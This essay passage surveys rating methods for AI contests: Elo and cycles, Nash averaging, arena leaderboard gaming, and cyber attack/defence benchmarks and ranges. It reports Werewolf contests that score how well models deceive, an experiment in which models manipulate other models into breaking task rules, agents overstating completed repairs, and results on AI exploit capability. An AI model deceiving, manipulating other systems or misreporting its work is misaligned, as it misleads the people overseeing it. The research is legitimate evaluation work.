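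Other contests use the same approach. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set puzzles for each other and receive separate ratings for setting and solving them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) rates overseers separately from the systems that try to evade them. In *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, the company Foaster describes rating seven models by role in Werewolf, with ten matches per pair. Ten matches can reveal only a very large gap, because an equally good opponent would lose by 7–3 or worse fairly often. Game Arena added its own Werewolf contest in February 2026. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led it, and says that playing both sides tests how well a model deceives and how well it detects deception.

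### Cycles

Giving each system a single rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If each option plays the other two 100 times, each has 100 wins and 100 losses, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pairing, although the winner of each is certain.

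Ratings can also look normal when the results contain a cycle. Suppose that in the earlier example A had beaten B 59–1, B had beaten C 59–1, and C had beaten A 31–29. The totals would again be 88, 60 and 32 wins, so the ratings would still be 241, 120 and 0. They would predict that A wins 80% of its games against C, even though C had won their series.

Balduzzi and colleagues' test for this is to multiply the odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If one rating per system fits the results exactly, the product is 1. It is about 1.7 for the original table, which chance could easily explain, and about 3,700 for the cyclic one.

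They found a real cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo used a network that judges positions (the value version), and another used a network that suggests moves (the policy version). The third program was Zen, made by a different developer. Elo ratings fitted to a pool of eight programs picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings:

| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
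|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

### Multidimensional Elo and its successors

The last column comes from the authors' first remedy, which gives each player a pair of coordinates (x, y) in addition to a rating r. The natural logarithm of the odds that player i beats player j becomes

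r_i − r_j + (x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j)

The part in brackets changes sign when the players swap places, as it should, and it can represent cycles in which each option beats the next. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, all three options can have a rating of 0, with rock at (2.3, 0), scissors at (−1.15, 1.99) and paper at (−1.15, −1.99), equally spaced around a circle. For rock against scissors, the part in brackets is 2.3 × 1.99 − 0 × (−1.15) = 4.6, which gives rock a 99% chance of winning. Scissors against paper and paper against rock also come to 4.6. Extra pairs of coordinates can describe more complicated cycles.

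This method has more numbers to adjust than Elo, so it fits a given table of results better, but predicting new games is harder. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that although real games often violate Elo's assumptions, Elo still frequently predicted results better than multidimensional Elo when there were few games per player. The more complex methods did better when there were many, so they are poorly suited to a contest with ten matches per pair.

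*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a later method for separating skill from cycles. It splits a table of results into several components, at most one of which is an ordinary ranking, while the rest are cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that in real games the order of the players usually holds, so A does beat C, and the more common fault is that the gaps between players do not add up as the formula requires. If so, a rating list can have everyone in the right order and still give the wrong odds for players far apart on it.

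### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' other remedy changes which opponents count. Imagine two managers who each choose a mix of players from the pool, such as 50% A and 50% B, and score points according to the log odds that their choice beats the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixes from which neither manager can gain by changing alone. If there are several, the method uses the most even one. Each player's Nash average is its expected log odds against the equilibrium mix. When one player beats all the others, the mix is that player alone, and every player is scored against it. In rock-paper-scissors, the mix is a third of each, and all three score zero.

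Nash averaging also solves the problem of duplicate entrants. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, and somebody enters a second copy of C. B now has two opponents it nearly always beats, and A has two it nearly always loses to. An Elo fit puts B about 180 points above A and predicts that B will win 74% of their games, but B wins only 1%. Nash averaging splits C's third of the mix between the two copies, and all four players still score zero.

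Nash averaging has drawbacks. Balduzzi and colleagues show that a small change in the results can abruptly change the best mix, and they warn that the user loses control over which opponents matter. The method also assumes the worst opponent, which is right for a security test but too harsh for choosing a model for ordinary work.

Preference voting adds a difficulty because the prompt matters as well as the two models. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* extends the approach to three players by treating the prompt as one of them. An equilibrium is much harder to compute with three players, and there may be several with no clear reason to prefer one, as with driving on the left or the right.

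### Where cycles are likely

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. The wide middle represents players of middling strength, who have many different styles that beat one another in cycles. Very strong and very weak players have fewer styles to choose from, so cycles become rarer towards both ends.

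*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof uses players who spend their early moves signalling who they are, then win or resign according to a fixed table. No sensible player does this, so the proof shows only that enormous cycles are possible. The paper's experiments on nine games are better evidence. Each used about 1,000 players, mostly search programs of varying strength, including some designed to lose. Every game showed the spinning-top shape, with more cycles among middling players than among very weak or very strong ones. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in chess data grouped by the players' ratings.

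There are exceptions. In Blotto, where players divide their troops among several battlefields, cycles keep growing with skill because any fixed plan has a counter. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that the number of cyclic results among the AlphaStar League's StarCraft programs was strongly related to strength, unlike in Hex. Even in Go, where there should be few cycles among the strongest players, some top-rated programs lose to weak players who know the right trick. In most games, a high rating makes an upset less likely but does not rule it out. Contests in which each side can prepare for a particular opponent may be more like Blotto than chess.

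### Who is in the pool

A model's rating can change even if the model stays the same. GPT-5.5's Game Arena rating fell from 311 to 284 points as the pool grew from 23 models to 39. The new opponents may not fully explain the drop, because Plomecka and colleagues had also moved some models to updated software. The choice of games also affects the ratings. Five of the ten are board games with no hidden information, so these make up half of the overall rating. Six other ways of combining the games kept at least four of the top five models in place, which suggests that the broad order is sound. The ratings still apply only to this pool, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* warns that ratings from different arenas cannot simply be subtracted from one another.

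Developers can influence a rating by choosing what to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If a developer publishes only the best of several scores, that score will on average be too high (the winner's curse). The researchers, several of whom work at Cohere, a competing developer, tested this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between.

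Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from that noise. With a margin of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave larger gains. Their paper reports about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that those numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

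Even after new votes remove the effect of luck, a model can still score well because it was tailored to Arena's voters. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and the higher-scoring one may be better or may just suit those voters. Arena considers choosing between versions this way a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. Willison thinks Arena's first reply to the paper avoided the central problem, that developers can submit dozens of models and leave the lower scores unpublished.

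Singh and colleagues also reported that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the figure for the small developer Reka peaked at 3.3%. Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for uneven numbers of contests, but it cannot make up for the lack of contests between retired models and newer ones.

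Arena has since changed some rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allows every developer to test several versions and promises a public list of retired models from June 2025. Under the April 2026 policy, Arena marks pre-release scores as preliminary and removes a model if the public version differs from the one it tested. These rules would catch a case like Llama 4, but a developer can still test many versions privately and choose which one to enter.

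### Voters' taste and false votes

People may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each such difference between two answers. The fit can then separate a model's general appeal from the appeal of its formatting. But a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and removing the effect of length would remove that advantage too.

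Votes can also be dishonest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites evidence that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking, and shows that removing 0.003% of genuine votes can have the same effect. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that people can also boost a model by nominating suitable opponents or choosing the language of their prompts. The number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, so Arena's main text leaderboard, with more than five million votes, is harder to manipulate than its smaller ones.

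These attacks threaten the order of the models more than the gaps between them. In late November 2026, the models in seventh to tenth place on Arena were within two points of each other, and a two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of votes. A few false votes could reorder all four, but creating a false lead of 100 points would take far more.

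## Scoring attack and defence on the same targets

Role ratings come from contests between two systems. Most cybersecurity tests instead give one model a fixed target, which is cheaper and easier to repeat. This kind of test can score attack, repair or both.

### Tests with only an attacker

ExploitBench, on which OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, scores only attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. V8's developers have already fixed these flaws, and the model receives both the fix and the vulnerable version. It then has 300 turns to work through 16 steps, from running the faulty code to full code execution, which means making the target run a program of the attacker's choice. Software checks each step, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Epoch AI explains that the usual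 score is the average share of steps reached, which gives partial credit.

Lee and Brumley's results show how much the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 depends on the stage. The table counts the flaws on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three runs.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 1.0 |
| Triggered the fault | 37 | 27 | 1.4 |
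| Gained some control inside V8's protective barrier | 35 | 13 | 2.7 |
| Gained some control beyond the barrier | 21 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Full code execution | 18 | 0 | no finite value |

The British and American institutes found the same pattern when they jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

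They also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that AISI had used to estimate how many months open-weight models lag behind in cyber capability. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attack and defence. This one simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, and the full attack takes 32 steps. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven.

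By average progress, K3 got 60% as far as the leaders. It completed the attack about a sixth as often and, unlike the leaders, never achieved full code execution. Partial credit is better for tracking progress because it shows improvement before a model can complete any attack. It also matters if a skilled person could take over where the model stops. Completed attacks are a better guide to what a model can do unaided, but with only ten attempts, the difference between one success and six is borderline statistically significant.

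The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers built in a route to the goal, and the attacker starts with access to the network. The institutes therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. Leaving out defenders and penalties for alarms could also distort the measured gap between two attackers, since a careful model gets no credit for staying unnoticed.

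The same kind of gap can also be measured in money. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's models attack 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million and the next-best model about $20 million. Most of the difference arose because only Mythos Preview succeeded against all 12, so a gap measured in dollars can depend on a few valuable contracts.

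All these figures compare one attacker with another, in tests with no defender. Attack tests also quickly become too easy, and ExploitBench can no longer measure a lead over GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater of the security company Armadin, who wants new tests to measure how much effort or money an attack takes.

### One model, both jobs

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on both attack and defence. It used 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw has three tasks. In the detection task, the agent must find a flaw without help and prove it with a working exploit. In the other two, it receives a description of the flaw and must exploit it or repair it. A repair succeeds if a known exploit stops working and the software still passes its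 other tests. Each of the eight agents had up to three attempts per task.

| Agent | Detection | Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex software with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Researchers' own software with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Researchers' own software with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

o3 looks far better at defence than at attack when it runs with Codex, but does about equally badly at both with the researchers' own software. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex's tools for editing code help with repairs but not with exploits. Codex with o4-mini refused to continue in 11% of cases, which may have lowered its attack score.

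The eight agents repaired flaws worth $69,508 in rewards and detected flaws worth $9,700, counting each flaw once for every agent that succeeded on it. Zhang and colleagues put no dollar figure on the exploit tasks because the harm from an attack is harder to price, so these totals don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

EVMbench, a smart-contract test, seems to show the opposite. It contains 117 serious flaws from 40 security audits, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 41.5% at repairing them. OpenAI thinks agents do best at attack because the goal is explicit, and they keep trying until they have drained the funds.

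Much of the disagreement between EVMbench and BountyBench comes from what the defender knows. In EVMbench, the repairing agent has to find the flaw itself. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws when the benchmark's developers told it which mechanism was broken, almost exactly BountyBench's figure for agents that receive a description. Hints also raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

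The exploit and repair scores on EVMbench don't cover the same flaws either. Peng and colleagues count only 24 flaws in the exploit tasks, out of 120 in the detection set. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four flaws labelled highly severe can't be exploited in practice.

Peng and colleagues also tested five agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. That result was soon out of date, because by May 2026 Mythos Preview had succeeded on all 12 of Cheng and colleagues' contracts, which also came from real thefts, although it had eight tries at each.

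A cleaner comparison tests attack and defence on the same flaws and gives both sides the same information. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) did this with 209 publicly known flaws.

| Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex is the only model that repaired more than it exploited, but GPT-5.5 outscored it by about 350 rating points as an attacker and 19 as a defender. GPT-5.3-Codex seems to favour defence only because it is a weaker attacker.

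Comparing two models in the same role is straightforward, but comparing one model's attack score with its repair score requires deciding what counts as equal skill, as it did for liars and honest players in Werewolf. Which score is higher also depends on the target. In five environments with unpublished flaws, Heldt and colleagues found higher average scores for repair in two and for attack in three. They warn that such a difference is not a calibrated measure of either side's advantage.

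### Why "repairs 90%, exploits 30%" can still favour the attacker

Codex with o4-mini repaired 90% of BountyBench's flaws and exploited about 30%. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so we can't conclude from these rates that the model helps defenders more than attackers. One repair, for example, needs only an extra condition in a single line of code. The marking can also be too lenient, because a repair may pass by blocking the known exploit while leaving the underlying fault in place.

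*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave 11 agents 213 flaws to repair, then tried variations of the original attack and checked whether the program still behaved correctly on harmless input. The three best agents stopped more than 97% of the original attacks but produced valid repairs for only 57 to 59% of the flaws. Averaged over all the agents, checking only the original attack overstated success by a factor of 1.83. BountyBench's other tests would catch some of these bad repairs, so its 90% is probably too high, but by a smaller factor.

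An attacker can also tell when an attempt has worked, while a defender often can't. In Heldt and colleagues' unpublished environments, agents reported 12 repairs as complete, but nine of them did not earn full marks. After a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 checks, though some of those checks tested unfinished repairs. Repeated attempts therefore help attackers more than defenders, because a defender with four candidate repairs may not know which one to install.

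The defender in a benchmark often has information that neither side would have at the start of a real contest. BountyBench describes the flaw, and PatchBench supplies an input that triggers it. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) removes this help. It plants flaws in real software and gives agents only a description of what the system does and what threats it faces. The agent has to repair every place where the flaw occurs without breaking anything. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67% of 250 tasks on a single attempt and 79% at least once in four attempts.

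An attacker may need only one remaining flaw. Suppose a defender repairs 90% of a system's flaws and an attacker can exploit 30% of those left. The chance that any given flaw lets the attacker in is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack is 26% with 10 flaws, 70% with 40 and 95% with 100.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers don't need a high success rate to make money. If an attempt costs $2 and a success earns $1,000, the attacker profits at any success rate above one in 500, while a defender who succeeded that rarely would be useless.

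A repair also has to reach every machine that runs the software. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes having a cyber capability from having protection in place. ExploitBench measures the danger between a repair's publication and its installation, since its models see the published repair and try to attack a version without it. An attacker could do the same to anyone who is slow to update, so publishing a repair can help attackers until users install it.

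### Flaws that one side can exploit and the other cannot repair

A better measure is the share of flaws that a given attacker can exploit and a given defender fails to repair. Heldt and colleagues' totals set limits on this share. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of the 209 flaws, and Opus 4.7 left 89 unrepaired. At least 81 flaws (201 + 89 − 209) and at most 89 are in both groups, so the share is between 39% and 43%. The same calculation works for every pairing.

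| Attacker | GPT-5.5 defends | GPT-5.3-Codex defends | Opus 4.7 defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11–15% | 12–16% | 39–43% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0–15% | 0–16% | 22–43% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0–15% | 0–16% | 20–43% |

When GPT-5.5 attacks, replacing Opus 4.7 with either of the other defenders cuts the exposed share by more than half. A single model's attack and repair scores would not show this. Some of the difference may come from the agent software, since Opus 4.7 ran in Claude Code and the other two ran in OpenCode.

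The true shares are probably higher, because a repair counted as successful if it stopped the observed fault, and Shen and colleagues found that such repairs often fail under closer inspection. The flaws are also public, so the models may have seen the official repairs in training. On an older benchmark of public flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' repairs closely resembled the developers' own.

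### Cost per exploit and cost per repair

Cost per success, which Irregular proposes, also puts both jobs on one scale. The table gives it for five of BountyBench's agents, assuming the published costs are totals for all 40 flaws. If they are averages per flaw, every figure should be 40 times higher, but the ratio between the two columns stays the same.

| Agent | Cost per exploit | Cost per repair |
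|---|---|---|
| Codex with o4-mini | $1.15 | $0.58 |
| Codex with o3 | $1.79 | $1.25 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.74 | $2.34 |
| Researchers' own software with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $2.33 | $2.75 |
| Researchers' own software with GPT-4.1 | $0.23 | $1.45 |

GPT-4.1 had similar success rates for exploits (55%) and repairs (50%), but each repair cost about six times as much as an exploit. For o4-mini, a repair cost half as much.

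Finding a flaw costs far more than exploiting or repairing one. Codex with o4-mini spent $70 on detection and succeeded twice, or $35 per flaw. Detection includes writing an exploit, so $35 is the attacker's whole cost, and a defender who finds the flaw the same way pays another 58 cents to repair it. The gap between cheap repairs and expensive exploits therefore almost disappears when detection is counted, although two successes are too few for a reliable price. It matters more that the defender needs to find every flaw when the attacker may need only one.

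Unaided repair has since become cheap. On CWE-bench, Opus 5.5 costs $1.85 per attempt, or $2.76 per successful repair. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs 4 cents per attempt and succeeds 58% of the time, so each successful repair costs 7 cents. For a defender who can check the results, the cheaper model is a reasonable choice for routine scans.

Cost per success can mislead when a model refuses to work. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved hacking challenge of any model tested, at 42 cents. But it solved only 9% of the challenges. It refused 91% of the attempts, and those refusals cost almost nothing.

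They also found that extra spending helped attack more than defence. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attack challenge increased the success rate from 76% to 86%. On a test of investigating past break-ins, raising it from $2.10 to $4.20 increased the score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The two tests differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but extra spending also helped defence only slightly on PatchBench, where five times the budget raised the best agent's score from 59.2% to 61.5%.

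These prices cover the AI and its tools but not the people who check and release a repair. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, propose a fuller formula:

cost per accepted repair = (finding + checking + preparing repairs + review and release) ÷ number of genuine flaws

Suppose an AI produces 100 reports at $5 each, and 20 describe genuine flaws. Checking each report takes an hour, and each genuine flaw takes four hours to repair and six more to review and release the repair. At $100 an hour, the total is $30,500, or $1,525 per repair. Making the AI free would save only $25 per repair, while automating the checks would save $500. These numbers are invented, but they show why a benchmark price of a few dollars is a poor guide to what a repair costs a company.

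### Time to exploit and time to repair

Whether the attacker succeeds may depend on who finishes first. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats discovery and repair as random waiting times and calculates how long a system can expect to remain compromised. A simple version assumes that both sides start together and that each is equally likely to finish on any given day. Then:

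odds that the exploit comes first = average time to repair ÷ average time to exploit

If an exploit takes ten days on average and an installed repair takes 30, the odds are 3 to 1 in the attacker's favor, so attackers exploit 75% of flaws before the repair arrives. This gives the attacker a lead of about 190 points on the rating scale. The expected time under compromise is 0.75 × 30, or 22.5 days per flaw.

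Suppose the defender spends three of its 30 days writing the repair and the other 27 reviewing and installing it. An AI that writes repairs instantly would lower the attacker's chance of finishing first only from 75% to 73%. Halving the time for review and installation instead would lower it to 62%. A benchmark that scores only the writing of repairs would credit only the smaller improvement.

Few data show both how long attackers take to exploit a flaw and how long vendors take to fix the same one. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced working exploits within two hours for 157 of the 898 known flaws in ExploitGym, counting only exploits that used the intended flaw. Shen and colleagues cite a 2021 average of 52 days for vendors to fix a flaw. Comparing these times would exaggerate the attacker's lead, because the model was told which flaw to exploit and some of the software's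 protections were switched off, while vendors often learn of a flaw before any attacker does. The repair figure is also old. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, after building AI into its process for finding, checking and releasing repairs.

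## Cyber exercises with a live opponent

In a live exercise, the attacker and defender react to each other, which a comparison of average repair and exploit times does not account for. An attacker who finds one route closed tries another, and the defender has to notice the intrusion, decide what to do and keep the network usable while the attack continues.

### What a live opponent adds

Some tests make the two sides take turns. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an attacking agent breaks into a system and reports how, and a defending agent then locates the fault, repairs it and checks that the rest of the system still works. This shows whether the defender can repair a reported fault, but its speed doesn't affect its score.

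Adaptation can matter as much as speed. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had one language model try to manipulate another into breaking the rules of its task. Depending on the defender, attackers succeeded in 0 to 1% of contests on the first attempt and in 7.9 to 16.8% when they had up to 15 attempts. The rise seems to come more from learning than from repetition. In a smaller experiment where all attackers had the same number of attempts, those that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those without that history won none. When defenders could remember earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31%.

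A live defender can also notice a noisy attacker and block it. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten professionals look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their agent, ARTEMIS, outscored nine of the ten people. But the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. In the exercises that Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI attackers set off thousands of alerts despite instructions to be stealthy. ARTEMIS might therefore have ranked lower against staff who were trying to stop it.

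### How an attack-and-defence match is scored

In an attack-and-defence capture-the-flag match, two teams receive identical machines with security flaws. Each team has to repair its own machine while breaking into the other's. The flags are secret strings stored in files. Reading the user flag proves that the attacker has an ordinary user's access, and reading the root flag proves full control.

Automated systems competed against each other in cyber exercises before language models did. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, they scanned machines, installed repairs and competed head-to-head on an isolated network. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in 2025, demonstrated automatic repair, but its entrants did not attack one another, so it measured defence without a live opponent.

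The scoring rules set how much an intrusion is worth compared with an interruption of service. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) awards 100 points for a user flag and 200 for a root flag. Software checks each service every minute, adding 13 points to the team's score if the service is working and subtracting 5 if it has failed. A team whose service never fails collects 260 points in a 20-minute match.

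A defender therefore ends up 18 points worse off for each minute a service is offline, because it loses 5 points and fails to earn 13. Taking a service down for five minutes to repair it loses the defender 90 points, which is worthwhile if it saves the user flag. At six minutes the loss is 108 points, and it would be better to let the attacker have the flag. If the organisers doubled the points for uptime, the sensible limit would be about three minutes. The winner's tactics may therefore suit the scoring rules better than they would suit a hospital or a bank.

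Teams can also reach the same combined score in very different ways. *Cybersecurity AI*, the October 2025 study of AI agents in such matches, includes two matches that ended 200–200. Both teams found and repaired flaws in one, while neither team found or repaired any flaws or broke into anything in the other.

### The same model on both sides

That study covers 23 matches on 20 different machines, run on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, so the matches compare the two roles, not different models. The defending agent could log in to its machine with full control, while the attacking agent received only the other machine's network address. Each match lasted 15 minutes.

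Attackers gained access in 13 of 46 attempts (28.3%), and only one captured a root flag. Defenders found a flaw in 28 cases and repaired at least one in 25 (54.3%). Defence is well ahead by that measure, but many defenders also broke something, often by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. Only 11 teams (23.9%) made a repair and kept every service running throughout, and only 7 (15.2%) also kept the attacker out.

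The attackers' odds of success are 13 ÷ 33, or 0.39. The ratio of the attackers' odds to the defenders' odds is below 1 when defence is ahead and above 1 when attack is ahead. The last row is calculated from the study's match-by-match results, using a definition that the study does not use.

| Defensive success means | Teams, out of 46 | Attackers' odds ÷ defenders' odds | 95% interval | Attackers' lead in rating points |
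|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.79 | −192 |
| Made a repair, kept all services up | 11 | 1.25 | 0.49 to 3.2 | +39 |
| Made a repair, kept all services up, kept the attacker out | 7 | 2.19 | 0.78 to 6.1 | +137 |
| Kept all services up and the attacker out, with or without a repair | 18 | 0.61 | 0.26 to 1.5 | −85 |

The advantage shifts from defence to attack when defenders must also keep their services running. It shifts back if a defence can count as successful without a repair, because 11 teams kept their services running and stayed secure without making one. Some of these teams were lucky in which opponent they faced, which is a reason to exclude them when measuring skill, though not when measuring only how often a system survives.

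Only the first ratio differs significantly from 1. The study describes the two stricter comparisons as near-parity, but 46 entries are too few to show that. With that many entries, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 25 percentage points or more. Detecting the difference between 28.3% and 23.9% with the same probability would take about 1,600 entries, or 800 matches. The intervals are consistent with attackers having anywhere from half the defenders' odds to several times those odds.

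The real uncertainty is probably larger because the two teams in a match face the same machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams made a repair or neither did, compared with about 12 expected if the results were independent. The 46 entries therefore provide less information than 46 independent trials would.

Fifteen minutes was also too short for many attacks, and people sometimes redirected agents that had gone off course. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, and the effect of the definition is the more lasting result.

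### CAIBench's matches between models

CAIBench put different models on the two sides. Its authors work at Alias Robotics, which developed one of the models, alias1. Each match lasted 20 minutes, and each team again had one attacking and one defending agent. If a tie counts as half a win, the results over ten machines convert to rating points as follows.

| alias1's opponent | Won | Tied | Lost | alias1's lead in rating points |
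|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | +35 |

Neither lead is distinguishable from zero. If alias1 and GPT-5 were equally good, six decisive games would split 4–2 or more unevenly about 69% of the time. These two results imply that GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by about 105 points, but the two models did not play each other, so nobody can check this. The total also combines attacking and defending, so a model could win by doing either well or by leaving its services alone.

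Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report a much larger lead for alias1 in a second experiment, which compared complete products, including the software around each model. Using the company's own software, alias1 scored 751 points, more than 2.6 times as many as the next-best product. But this comparison takes alias1's best scores from four matchups, while each rival had only one, and it covers only two machines, both from the easiest level. Across the four matchups, alias1 averaged 69.6% of the available points, compared with 42.6% each for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a lead of 1.6 times that is still based on very few matches.

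### Longer exercises on whole networks

Cyber ranges allow longer contests on larger networks, including ones with defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, also largely from Alias Robotics, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model the company developed.

On a simulated network of 30 machines with no defender, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags in an hour. When a single defending agent controlled every machine, the attacker captured none. The defense cost $1.31 with Opus 4.6 and $2.05 with alias2-mini. The defending agents blocked so many network connections that every server became unreachable. Because uptime was not scored, switching off the whole network would have earned the same perfect score.

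The tie between the two defenders is therefore weak evidence that they are equally capable, because a test that gives full marks for blocking everything cannot distinguish a skilled defender from a crude one. The two differed widely as attackers, with Opus 4.6 capturing 67 of 164 flags across eight networks and alias2-mini capturing none. The paper's percentages also need a baseline, because it credits some defenders with protecting 33% of the flags on the larger network, where the attacker also missed 33% when nobody was defending.

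Two professional exercises lasted much longer. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and administrators' passwords.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 6 machines in 5.1 hours, 11 in a second session of 4.2 hours | 6 in 12.2 hours | 11 in 4.8 hours |
| Two linked organisations | 3 machines in a first session of 4.2 hours, 16 after about 48 hours | 0 in 6.9 hours | 0 in 4.7 hours |

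On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed the passwords but left the default logins on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found a record of the defender's own commands and read the new password from it. A test against a fixed target could not have revealed this weakness, because the defender created it during the exercise. alias2-mini spotted the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. But it changed no passwords and later locked itself out of its own machine.

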